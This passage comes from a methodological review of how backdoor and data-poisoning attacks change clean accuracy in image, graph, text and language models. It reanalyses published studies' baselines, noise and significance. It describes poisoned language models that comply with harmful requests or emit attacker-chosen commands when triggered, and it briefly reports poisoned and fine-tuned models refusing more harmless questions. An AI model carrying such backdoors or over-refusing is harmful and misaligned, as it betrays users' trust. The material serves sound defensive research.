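| Gu and colleagues, US traffic signs, four attacks | 1 | not stated | 90.0% | −3.6 to +0.2 |
| Gu and colleagues, Swedish signs after retraining | 1 | not stated | 72.7% | +2.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, four image datasets | not stated | 10,000 or 12,630 | 44.9 to 98.8% | on the project's leaderboard |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, BadNets at 10% | 11 | 10,000 | 93.7% | −2.06 |
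| *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, digits | 1 | 2,000 | 84.0 to 94.8% | −1.15 to +0.15 |
| The same study, clothing | 1 | 2,000 | 76.7 to 84.6% | −3.30 to 0.00 |
| *TEMPO-Diffusion*, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10,000 | 84.1 to 85.5% | −4.74 to −0.82 |
| The same study, two sets of traffic signs | 1 | 12,630 and 8,000 | 97.7 to 98.8% | −2.21 to +0.18 |
| *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, its own attack | 5 | a quarter of each graph | 46.1 to 86.5% | −1.38 to +0.10 |

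For the single-run studies, a reader has to estimate the noise from the clean accuracy and the size of the test set.

### Ninety digit networks and one baseline

Gu and colleagues trained 90 poisoned digit networks, one for each pairing of a source digit with a different target digit, and compared them all with one clean network. On clean digits, the poisoned networks' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the clean network's to 0.17 points above it, a spread of 0.22 points, or 22 test images.

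Seed noise alone could produce a spread that wide, so the spread is not evidence that some pairs of digits damage accuracy more than others. At 0.5% error on n = 10,000 images, √(error/(2n)) gives a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points. The best and worst of 90 such runs would typically differ by about 0.25 points (4.9 standard deviations).

The middle of the range is a loss of 0.06 points. The poison may have caused this loss, or the clean network may have scored high by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.05 points, chance alone would produce an offset at least this large in about one experiment in four. Training 90 poisoned networks doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they are all compared with the same clean network. Averaging ten clean runs would have cut the baseline's standard error to about 0.016 points, enough to distinguish a common loss of 0.06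 points from chance.

The paper prints all 90 errors in a grid, with a row for each source digit and a column for each target. Averaging each column would better test whether the target digit matters. Each average would cover nine networks, so its standard error would be about 0.017 points, and the shared baseline would cancel when columns are compared.

Gu and colleagues retuned the training settings for some of the poisoned networks, which is another source of variation. They don't say which ones, so a reader can't exclude those networks or compare them with the rest.

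The all-to-all attack labels each triggered digit as the next digit up. The paper's table gives an average clean error of 0.50% for the clean network and 0.48% for the poisoned one, a difference of 0.02 points, but the text reports an improvement of 0.03 points. The discrepancy comes from rounding, since the errors for the ten digits average 0.505% and 0.478%, a difference of 0.027 points, or about three images. No digit's error changed by more than about two images. These differences are too small to show whether poisoning improves clean accuracy.

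### Changes that the average hides

Gu and colleagues also poisoned a network that finds traffic signs in US road photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. In three of the attacks, they falsely labeled stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

| Signs in clean photographs | Clean network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
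| Speed limit | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warning | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

With the flower sticker, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 points. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. These signs are the target class, so the false labels should, if anything, raise accuracy on them. All three networks are compared with the same baseline, so part of the drop could come from the baseline scoring high on speed-limit signs by chance.

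The dataset has 8,612 images, but the paper doesn't state how many were used for testing. If it was a fifth, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The average changes for the yellow square (−0.7) and the flower (+0.2) would then be within the noise. The average drops of 2.9 points for the bomb and 3.6 points for a fourth attack, which gave signs with the yellow square a random wrong label, would be too large for noise of that size. But networks that find signs as well as classify them may vary more between runs than the formula predicts.

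The gain of 2.2 points comes from a second stage, in which a user downloads the poisoned US network and retrains its last three layers on clean Swedish signs in five categories. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean images, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from the clean US one. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points on mandatory signs but fell by 4.6 on warning signs and 3.9 on prohibitory ones. Such large changes in both directions look more like variation between two retraining runs than a general benefit of poisoning. Repeating the retraining from the same two US networks would show how much these scores vary.

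One set of single runs is more convincing, although it concerns edited weights rather than poisoned data. To strengthen the backdoor, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor k, then retrained on Swedish signs. As k rose from 1 to 100 in six steps, clean accuracy fell at every step, from 74.9% to 59.4%. If k had no effect, the chance of all seven scores being in falling order would be 1 in 5,040.

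Here too, the size of the loss depends on the control. The text reports a 3% loss at k = 20, but the table shows a loss of 6.6 points compared with k = 1 and 4.4 points compared with the clean network.

Clean-label attacks can damage one class more predictably. Wu and colleagues applied such an attack to CIFAR-10 and tested the poisoned models on a clean sample of the training images. The models classified 99% of these images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that models fit clean data less well at high poisoning rates. A more specific explanation is that at 10% the attacker has altered all 5,000 images of the target class, so the model trains on no unaltered images of that class. If it classified almost all images from the other nine classes correctly, but only a quarter of the unmarked target-class images, it would score about 92%.

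A clean-label attacker poisons only images from the target class, so the poisoning rate can't exceed 1% on a dataset with 100 equally sized classes. A rate that is mild on a dataset with fewer classes can therefore be impossible on one with 100.

### Reading the BackdoorBench leaderboard

Wu and colleagues' main experiment covers 12 attacks, four datasets, four architectures and poisoning rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10%. A complete grid would contain 960 poisoned models before any defence is applied. The article shows these models' clean accuracy only in a plot, which covers one architecture at the 5% rate. It refers readers to the supplement and the leaderboard for the full results. It lists each clean baseline as a single number, with no measure of spread.

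The table gives those baselines. The number in brackets is the smallest difference between one clean and one poisoned run that would be significant at the 5% level, if run-to-run noise follows √(error/(2n)). GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
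| CIFAR-10 | 93.65% (0.49) | 92.09% (0.55) | 92.4% (0.54) | 96.56% (0.36) |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97% (1.06) | 66.48% (1.13) | 73.46% (1.01) | 84.59% (0.77) |
| GTSRB | 98.11% (0.24) | 98.01% (0.25) | 97.60% (0.27) | 98.84% (0.19) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.81% (1.27) | 44.94% (1.45) | 66.11% (1.14) | 76.98% (0.94) |

A half-point change in accuracy is borderline detectable on CIFAR-10, clearly detectable on GTSRB and too small to detect on Tiny ImageNet. These thresholds apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. Each baseline is compared with up to 60 poisoned models (12 attacks at five poisoning rates), so some changes will cross the threshold by chance, and a baseline with unusually high or low accuracy shifts all the measured changes in the same direction.

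The leaderboard is better suited to measuring how clean accuracy changes with the poisoning rate. A reader can average the clean accuracy of the 12 attacks at each rate and compare the averages without the baseline. For PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the difference between the averages at 0.1% and 10% would have a standard error of about 0.07 points from seed noise. Attacks with their own training schedule, such as WaNet, can be included if they use the same schedule at every rate. Clean-label attacks should be averaged separately, because at 10% they poison every image in the target class.

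For a single attack, the eleven-seed comparison by Xu and colleagues is much stronger evidence than any leaderboard entry. In that comparison, BadNets reduced accuracy more than missing data should. Networks usually learn triggered images faster than clean ones, but Wu and colleagues found that they learned BadNets images on CIFAR-10 more slowly in some settings, which may help explain the larger drop. They suspect that the small patch doesn't survive the random alterations of the images. When a random crop removes the patch, the network trains on an ordinary picture with a false label and no trigger to associate with it. Training both arms without random crops would test this explanation.

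### When the seed hardly matters

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tests three older kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) classify an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, and a random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The study trains them on 8,000 images of digits or clothing (from the Fashion-MNIST dataset). The trigger is a white square, and the target class is 0. Here are the changes in clean accuracy, in points.

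| Classifier and data | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Linear SVM, digits | −0.70 | +0.15 | −1.15 |
| Random forest, digits | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Logistic regression, clothing | −0.65 | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Linear SVM, clothing | −0.50 | −0.25 | −3.30 |
| Random forest, clothing | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.10 |

Compared with training on clean data, the linear SVM on digits lost 0.70 points of accuracy at 5% poison, gained 0.15 at 10% and lost 1.15 at 20%. Extra poison is unlikely to have reversed the first loss. The 5% and 10% results differ by 17 test images, probably because of which training images the attack altered, since each poison rate was tested with only one random choice of them. Repeating each test with new poisoned images would measure this variation. New seeds on the same poisoned data would miss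 nearly all of it, because training a linear SVM is a problem with one best solution, and a solver that has converged reaches almost the same result with any seed. The random forest also makes random choices when it builds each tree, so both new poisoned images and new seeds matter there.

The 3.30-point loss on clothing is too large to attribute to the choice of test images. The clean SVM made 467 errors on the 2,000 images and the poisoned one made 533. If the two models had no errors in common, exactly one of them would be wrong on 1,000 images, and McNemar's statistic would be 65²/1,000, or 4.2. Any overlap makes the statistic larger, so it exceeds the threshold of 3.84 whatever the individual predictions were. None of the other 17 changes passes this worst-case test. The test shows that these two models differ, but another random choice of poisoned images might give a smaller loss.

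Class imbalance is one possible cause. At 20%, the attack relabels 1,600 images from the other nine classes as class 0. Class 0 grows from 800 images to 2,400, and each of the others shrinks to about 620. In the clothing data, class 0 is T-shirts, which look much like shirts and pullovers, so a bias towards class 0 probably causes more errors there than with digits. Counting how many shirts the poisoned SVM labels as T-shirts would test this. Logistic regression lost less than a point under the same imbalance, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

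The trigger prevents more of the harm from false labels in some classifiers than in others. Averaged over the six settings, random false labels without a trigger lowered accuracy by 4.0 points for logistic regression and 4.8 for the SVM, while the backdoor lowered it by 0.4 and 1.0. The trigger made little difference for the random forest, which lost only 0.5 points to random false labels and 0.3 to the backdoor. The comparison isn't exact, because the random false labels were spread over all classes and the backdoor's were concentrated on class 0.

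### Losses larger than the poison should cause

*TEMPO-Diffusion* poisons a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. When a user requests pictures of one particular class, some of them contain a magenta square. Depending on the attack, a marked picture shows the requested class, one other class or any class. The user then trains a ResNet-50 classifier on the generated pictures.

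The study reports how often the square appears in pictures of the requested class. Dividing that rate by the number of classes approximates the poisoning rate of the classifier's training set. The last two columns give the range across the three attacks for a slow and a fast method of generating pictures. CALISA is a new collection of Canadian and US traffic signs.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Change, slow generation (points) | Change, fast generation (points) |
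|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 to 2.9% | −1.39 to −1.01 | −4.74 to −0.82 |
| GTSRB | 0.1 to 0.5% | −0.63 to +0.09 | −2.21 to −1.51 |
| CALISA | 0.1 to 0.5% | −0.91 to −0.70 | −0.06 to +0.18 |

For the attack that shows one other class, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 1.39 points with slow generation and 0.82 points with fast generation. Because of seed noise in the classifier, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The 1.39-point drop is hard to attribute to that noise, and the 0.82-point drop is borderline.

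Several of the larger losses look too large to come from the marked pictures. As explained earlier, an ideal learner loses at most p/(1 − p) in accuracy at a poisoning rate p. The loss of 4.74 points on CIFAR-10 occurred at a poisoning rate of about 1.2%, and the loss of 2.21 points on GTSRB at about 0.2%. A real network can lose more than an ideal learner, but it is unlikely to lose ten times more unless something else has changed.

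Poisoning may have changed the generator's other pictures. With fast generation on CIFAR-10, a standard measure of picture quality was worse for all three poisoned generators than for the clean one. On GTSRB, that measure barely changed, but accuracy still fell by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Chance may also play a part, because retraining a generator gives different pictures even without poison, and the study reports no repeats of this step. It is also unclear whether the baseline classifier was trained on real photographs or on pictures from an unpoisoned generator. If it was trained on real photographs, the losses include any effect of training on generated pictures. A good control would be to train several clean generators, then train a separate classifier on each one's pictures.

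### Five runs in each of twelve graph settings

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* introduces BA-Logic, a clean-label attack on classifiers that label the items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each item's own features and those of its neighbours. The study tests the attack on four graphs with three classifier designs, GCN, GAT and GIN. These are the changes in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

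| Graph | GCN | GAT | GIN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
| Pubmed | −0.35 | −1.38 | −0.30 | −0.68 |
| Flickr | −0.16 | −1.16 | −0.08 | −0.47 |
| Arxiv | −0.76 | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.43 |

Clean accuracy fell in eleven of the twelve settings. Each setting has its own baseline, so a sign test is reasonable, and it gives p ≈ 0.006. The three results on each graph share that graph's characteristics, so a more cautious analysis uses only the four per-graph means. These average −0.49 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.29. This is good evidence that BA-Logic slightly lowers clean accuracy on graphs like these. GAT seems to lose the most, but four graphs are too few to be sure.

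The results table gives no standard deviations for clean accuracy, so it is unclear how precise any single entry is. One rival attack, GTA-C, appears twice in what seems to be the same setting on Pubmed, with clean accuracies of 85.1% and 86.17%. Two other rival attacks have the same clean accuracy as each other on Flickr, to two decimal places, for each of the three classifiers. This is probably a copying error, so it makes sense to count those results only once.

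The study concludes that BA-Logic stays close to clean accuracy while other attacks lose significantly more. This is true on average, with the six other attacks losing 1.7 points and BA-Logic losing 0.5. Most of the gap comes from Cora, the smallest of the four graphs. Without Cora, the average losses are 0.8 and 0.5 points. BA-Logic had the highest clean accuracy of the seven attacks in six settings and the lowest in three.

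One of those three settings is GAT on Flickr, where all six rival attacks scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher than the clean baseline. A baseline that was low by chance would explain this better than six attacks each improving accuracy. If so, BA-Logic's measured loss of 1.16 points understates its real loss.

Another competing attack, ERBA, is almost a control. It attaches random patterns of links to training items without changing their labels. On Flickr and Arxiv, its attack success was 0.02% or less, but clean accuracy still changed by between −1.93 and +1.44 points. Changes of that size in this study are therefore not evidence that learning a backdoor lowers clean accuracy.

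### Poisoning rate and difficulty

Clean accuracy generally falls as the amount of poison increases. Gu and colleagues found that the error on clean digits rises with the share of triggered images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports an average loss of 0.3 points at 5% and 10% poison and 1.0 point at 20%. Without the SVM on clothing, the loss at 20% was 0.6 points. The graph study tested four earlier attacks on Pubmed, and their average clean accuracy was 85.3% with 100 poisoned items, 85.1% with 200 and 84.9% with 300. Accuracy fell at both steps for three of the four attacks, which would happen in less than 2% of experiments if the number of poisoned items had no effect. These trends don't depend on a clean baseline because they compare different amounts of poison with each other.

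These results don't show how clean accuracy changes at poisoning rates of 1% or below, where many attacks already work. No study in the first table measures the change at those rates precisely enough to tell a loss of 0.1 points from zero. Extrapolating linearly from the loss at 20% would assume that the loss is proportional to the amount of poison, but the jump between 10% and 20% in the older classifiers suggests it is not.

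The evidence on task difficulty is weaker, partly because the comparison depends on whether the loss is measured in points of accuracy or as a relative increase in errors. The older classifiers lost an average of 0.3 points on digits and 0.8 on clothing, which is harder even without poison, but errors rose by similar proportions, about 3% and 4%. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, the average loss was 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, the harder task, and 1.1 on GTSRB, but errors rose by about 14% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on GTSRB. On the graphs, the average loss was about the same on Flickr (46% clean-model accuracy) as on Cora (84%).

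### Which results reach print

An attack that visibly lowers clean accuracy is harder to publish as stealthy. Researchers proposing a new attack therefore have a reason to adjust the trigger, the poisoning rate or the training settings until the drop is small, and less reason to tune the clean model as carefully. If the comparison uses only one run of each model, they can also stop at the first good result. Both practices would make the accuracy drops reported for new attacks too small.

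Studies probably overstate how much rival attacks reduce clean accuracy. The graph study had to adapt four of its six rivals because their original versions change labels. One of the adapted attacks lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points on Cora. The attack itself may have caused that drop, or the adapted version may have needed more tuning.

The accuracy losses stated in a paper's text can be smaller or larger than those in its tables. Gu and colleagues describe the drop for their traffic-sign backdoors as less than 1%, but two of the four attacks lost 2.9 and 3.6 points. The text of *TEMPO-Diffusion* puts all losses on traffic signs below 2%, but its table includes losses of 2.09 and 2.21 points. The same text gives a loss of about 12% on CIFAR-10, while the largest in the table is 4.74 points. It is therefore safer to recalculate the changes from the accuracies in the tables.

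A reader could test whether the inventors' tuning reduces an attack's reported clean-accuracy loss by comparing the paper that introduced the attack with later papers that use it as a baseline, for the same dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. If the tuning matters, the first paper should report a smaller loss. The BackdoorBench leaderboard could supply a third estimate, from researchers who were not promoting a new attack.

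## Changes reported for language models, where few runs are affordable

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so it has no single clean accuracy. Researchers mostly use benchmark scores, the share of questions in a public test that the model answers correctly. If the model has one task, such as sorting film reviews, they can use its accuracy on that task when the trigger is absent. They can also measure the loss on clean text, which falls as the model gives more probability to the words that come next in the text.

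"Clean accuracy" sometimes has a narrower meaning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, use it for the share of trigger-free prompts on which the model doesn't show the backdoor behaviour, such as switching from English to German. A model can score 100% on this measure even if poisoning has made it worse at other tasks.

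Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, one pretraining run of a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) took 4.5 days on 16 H200 graphics processors. Detecting a change of 0.2 points when σ is 0.15 takes nine runs per arm, or 18 in total, which would occupy those processors for 81 days. The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained have 13 billion parameters and were trained on 2.6 times as much text, so each run took roughly eight times as much computation.

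### Standard errors from the questions

With one clean and one poisoned model, a researcher can still calculate how much the result depends on the choice of questions. Each question counts as +1 if only the poisoned model gets it right, −1 if only the clean model does, and 0 otherwise. The average is the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share q of the n questions, and the difference is small, its standard error is about

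√(q/n).

Suppose two models each score 60% on 1,000 questions, and let q be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If their answers were unrelated, q would be 48%, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 2.2 points. Models with similar training usually fail on many of the same questions, which lowers q. If q is 10%, the standard error is 1.0 point. Readers can't calculate q from the two scores alone, so they need the models' individual answers. When several questions refer to one passage, the researcher should treat the passage as a single observation, because a model that misreads it may get all of them wrong.

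Like McNemar's test, this standard error leaves out training noise, so it is too small if identical runs differ in true quality, as they did for BERT-large. Pretraining runs may differ in the same way, so the question-level standard error is best treated as a minimum.

### One poisoned copy of Pythia

Souly and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of a single poisoned version of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with those of the original, which they rescored. To make the poisoned version, they resumed training from a published checkpoint at step 142,000 of 143,000, using five batches of poisoned text followed by 995 ordinary batches.

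The last column below gives the question-level standard error, assuming that exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of the questions. The numbers of questions are those of the standard test sets.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clean | Poisoned | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1,172 | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 2,376 | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 | 0.5 |
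| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 5,153 | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| LogiQA, logic puzzles | 651 | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 1,838 | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| SciQ, science exams | 1,000 | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 | 0.7 |
| WinoGrande, what a pronoun refers to | 1,267 | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag, likely next sentence | 10,042 | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 | 0.2 |

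Souly and colleagues conclude that there is "no significant difference" because the differences look small, but they report no test or error bars. The calculation above supports their conclusion if the only uncertainty considered is the choice of questions. The largest change, on LogiQA, is about seven questions, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if nine or fewer questions were answered correctly by just one of the two models. The eight changes average −0.04 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.4 to +0.4.

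The clean model's own scores also moved when Souly and colleagues measured them again. On LogiQA they got 23.0%, while the published figure was 21.5%, a larger gap than the one between the clean and poisoned models. Small differences in the evaluation software or the wording of prompts could cause this, so both arms need exactly the same evaluation. (The table also lists a published SciQ score of 99.1% next to a replicated 91.1% and gives the difference as zero, so 99.1% is probably a misprint.)

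The two models share 99.3% of their training, so they probably differ less by chance than two models pretrained separately would. But the comparison only shows that a short period of poisoning near the end of training did little lasting damage to this model. Poisoning spread through the whole of pretraining could have a different effect.

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with three seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. They report no benchmark scores for these models, and every model received at least 100 poisoned documents, so there is no clean model for comparison. They checked the perplexity of text that the models generated without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so this check reveals gibberish but can miss wrong answers in fluent text.

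Benchmark scores for the 72 models would be useful even without models trained without poison for comparison. The smallest size has 27 models in nine combinations. Pooling the spread within each combination would give a 95% interval for σ of about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate, much narrower than any three-seed comparison could give. The scores could also show a trend between 100 and 500 poisoned documents, although a large one is unlikely because 250 documents make up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

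### A gain of 25 points

In the same study, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained for chat, on 1,000 examples. In the poisoned dataset, 100 of these showed the model complying with a harmful request that contained the trigger. They then picked one poisoned model at random and tested it on 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
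|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model beat the clean control by 25, 13 and 11 points. The 25-point gap is significant under McNemar's test even if the two models' correct answers overlapped as little as possible. The other two gaps would not be significant in that case, so their significance depends on how much the correct answers overlapped.

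Even a real difference between these two models would not show that poisoning makes a model more capable. Souly and colleagues note that part of the fall after fine-tuning came from models that no longer answered with the letter of a multiple-choice option, so the benchmark partly measures whether a model kept to the answer format. They also suggest that the poisoned training set was more varied. Their recipe matches the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that the model should refuse. If the control followed that recipe, it contained no poisoned examples and no refusals, and the two training sets differ by 200 examples instead of 100. A better control would keep the refusals and replace only the poisoned examples.

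Knowledge benchmarks can also miss other changes in behaviour without the trigger, such as refusals that a user would notice. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the original model refused 6% of the questions, the clean control 29% and the poisoned model 39%.

### Twelve poisoned runs against one clean run

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives a fairer test of poison that is spread through pretraining. It includes twelve poisoned models and one clean model at each of three model sizes. The twelve cover each combination of two triggers and two styles of poisoned document with three seeds, all at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

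At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% over five benchmarks and the clean model scored 58.3%. At the other two sizes, the poisoned models' averages were also within one point of the clean model's. The models were then trained further as assistants that write computer commands and tested on 300 trigger-free requests. At the largest size, the six models poisoned with the more effective document style got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

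The 2.6-point gap is about eight requests. If a poisoned model and the clean one disagreed on 20% of the requests, the question-level standard error for that pair would also be 2.6 points. Averaging six poisoned models reduces this error somewhat.

For the benchmark average, the change between one clean run and twelve poisoned runs has a standard error of σ√(1/12 + 1), or 1.04σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Almost all of that error comes from having only one clean run. The study plots the lowest and highest scores of the poisoned models, and a reader can estimate σ from the gap between them, which for twelve runs is on average about 3.3σ. If σ were 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the change would be about −1.0 to +1.4.

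The study concludes that poison "does not reduce model capability" and that a test on clean inputs would not reveal the backdoor. The claim about testing is well supported, since a user without a clean copy of the model to compare against could not notice a difference this small. The claim about capability is too strong, because a loss of half a point would fit the data equally well.

Splitting the same thirteen runs into five clean runs and two seeds for each kind of poison would have reduced the standard error of the change from 1.04σ to 0.57σ. It would also have made the estimate of the attack success rate less precise, and that rate varied widely between seeds and was the study's main subject.

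Even the better design could not detect the loss that missing data should cause. With b = 0.5, replacing 0.1% of the text would raise the error by a factor of about 1.0005, or 0.02 points on an error of 42% if benchmark errors follow the same power law. With σ = 0.5, detecting that increase would take almost 10,000 pretraining runs per arm. At such low poisoning rates, an equivalence test with a margin chosen beforehand is a more realistic goal.

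### A test set of 116 prompts

Fine-tuning a small add-on module takes far less compute than pretraining. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* trains such modules to decide whether a prompt is an injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into another program. Its first sweep varies the number of poisoned examples, with one run per setting. The test set has 116 prompts, so each score converts exactly to a number of correct answers.

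| Poisoned examples added | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.7% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Correct out of 116 | 111 | 112 | 113 | 112 | 111 | 110 |

The accuracies span only three prompts. With 4.3% error, √(error/(2n)) gives a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points, or 1.6 prompts, so six identical runs would typically spread over about four prompts. The apparent rise in accuracy with a little poison and fall with more could therefore be noise, although poison acting as a regulariser at low doses might produce the same pattern.

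A later sweep covers every number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, with three seeds each. The ten average accuracies range from 94.5% to 96.8%, with no clear trend, and their standard deviation is 0.72 points. Multiplying by √3 gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points for a single run, close to the 1.4 that the formula predicts. Chance could therefore explain all the variation between these poison counts. The sweep includes no clean runs, but its 30 runs average 95.7%, the same as the single clean run in the first sweep.

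The study later repeats the attack with other base models and with smaller and larger modules (lower or higher "rank"). These experiments include several clean seeds, and taken together, their results differ from the earlier ones.

| Base model and rank | Clean runs | Clean mean | Poisoned runs | Poisoned mean | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1 | 95.7% | 30 | 95.7% | 0.0 |
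| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 97.4% | 3 | 96.3% | −1.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 96.6% | 3 | 95.4% | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 98.1% | 15 | 97.2% | −0.9 |
| Llama 1B, rank 16 | 3 | 98.0% | 3 | 96.0% | −2.0 |

The Llama row uses the three individual scores that the paper lists, which average 96.0%. The paper gives their mean as 94.8%, perhaps because the modules were evaluated twice.

If the noise is estimated as √(error/(2n)) and each row is weighted by its precision, the average change is −1.1 points, with a 95% interval of −1.8 to −0.3. Together, the five rows are moderate evidence of a loss, though none would be convincing alone. The study itself describes clean accuracy as preserved.

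However, all these models answer the same 116 prompts, and a loss of 1.1 points means about one more wrong answer per model. A list of the prompts each model got wrong would show whether the extra errors fall on the same few prompts. If they do, the loss could be much smaller or larger on another test set.

Such a list would also help identify the cause. The false labels teach the model to call injections harmless, so the damage should be mostly missed injections. The sweep of 30 runs shows no sign of this, as its models caught 94.0% of the trigger-free injections on average, compared with 91.7% for the single clean run.

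### Text classifiers that failed to train

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested one clean-label attack at seven poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. They used two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST2, and a set of comments labelled hateful or not. Clean accuracy stayed around 90% on all three. They report these scores only in a plot and mention no repeated runs in the paper.

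The size of the test set determines how small a change in accuracy a flat curve can rule out. On SST2, which has 1,821 test reviews, two single runs must differ by about 1.4 points before the difference exceeds what chance would produce. On IMDB, which has 25,000, 0.3 points would be enough. Both thresholds are minimums, because fine-tuned language models often vary by more than that between seeds.

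Kirci and Gursoy trained four kinds of network at a fixed poisoning rate of 2%, using four attacks and four ways of choosing which texts to poison. This gave 16 poisoned models per network on each dataset, all compared with one clean model. The results for IMDB follow.

| Network | Clean model | Mean of poisoned models | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 92.5% | −0.5 |
| DistilBERT | 91.9% | 91.95% | +0.05 |
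| RoBERTa, without three low runs | 92.9% | 93.8% | +0.9 |
| LSTM | 86.3% | 86.1% | −0.2 |

All 16 poisoned BERT models scored below their clean model, and the 13 remaining RoBERTa models all scored above theirs. Each comparison depends on a single clean run, so both results would be explained if the clean BERT model scored high by chance and the clean RoBERTa model scored low by chance. The four changes average 0.05 points, with a 95% interval of about one point either way.

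Three RoBERTa models were left out after their scores were known. They scored 85.7%, 84.5% and 50.0%, the last no better than guessing. Including them turns the gain of 0.9 points into a loss of 2.9.

Failed training is harder to spot on the hateful comments. Thirteen of the 16 poisoned RoBERTa models scored exactly 86.0%, compared with 90.5% for the clean model. Different attacks are unlikely to cause exactly the same loss so often. Probably 86% of the test comments belong to one class, and these models assign that class to every comment without a trigger. The attack success rate was exactly zero for 11 of the 13, as expected from a model that always gives the same answer. If this explanation is right, the 4.5-point drop means that these models learned nothing useful.

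One successful clean run isn't enough to show that RoBERTa fails less often without poison. Reporting accuracy for each class would have exposed the failures immediately.

### Getting more out of a few runs

Researchers who can't repeat pretraining can instead repeat a later part of training that takes less compute. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining at the largest model size took 72 processor-days, and all the training after it took about 4. Repeating the later stages five times from the one clean pretrained model would take less than a third of the compute of a new pretraining run. Averaging the five results would greatly reduce the noise from those stages, but not the random variation from pretraining.

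Branching from a late checkpoint takes even less compute. The Pythia comparison needed only 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so ten branches would take about 7% of the compute of a full run. Five clean and five poisoned branches, each with its own order of training text, would give a proper standard error for the effect of late poison, but they would not measure the effect of poison that arrives early in training.

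Researchers can average the scores of several late checkpoints from each run instead of using only the final score, but this removes only part of the noise. If the scores within a run have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five reduces the standard deviation by about 18%. Both arms must use the same steps, and the researcher should choose those steps before seeing the scores. Because checkpoints from the same run are correlated, dividing the spread of five by √5 would give far too small an error.

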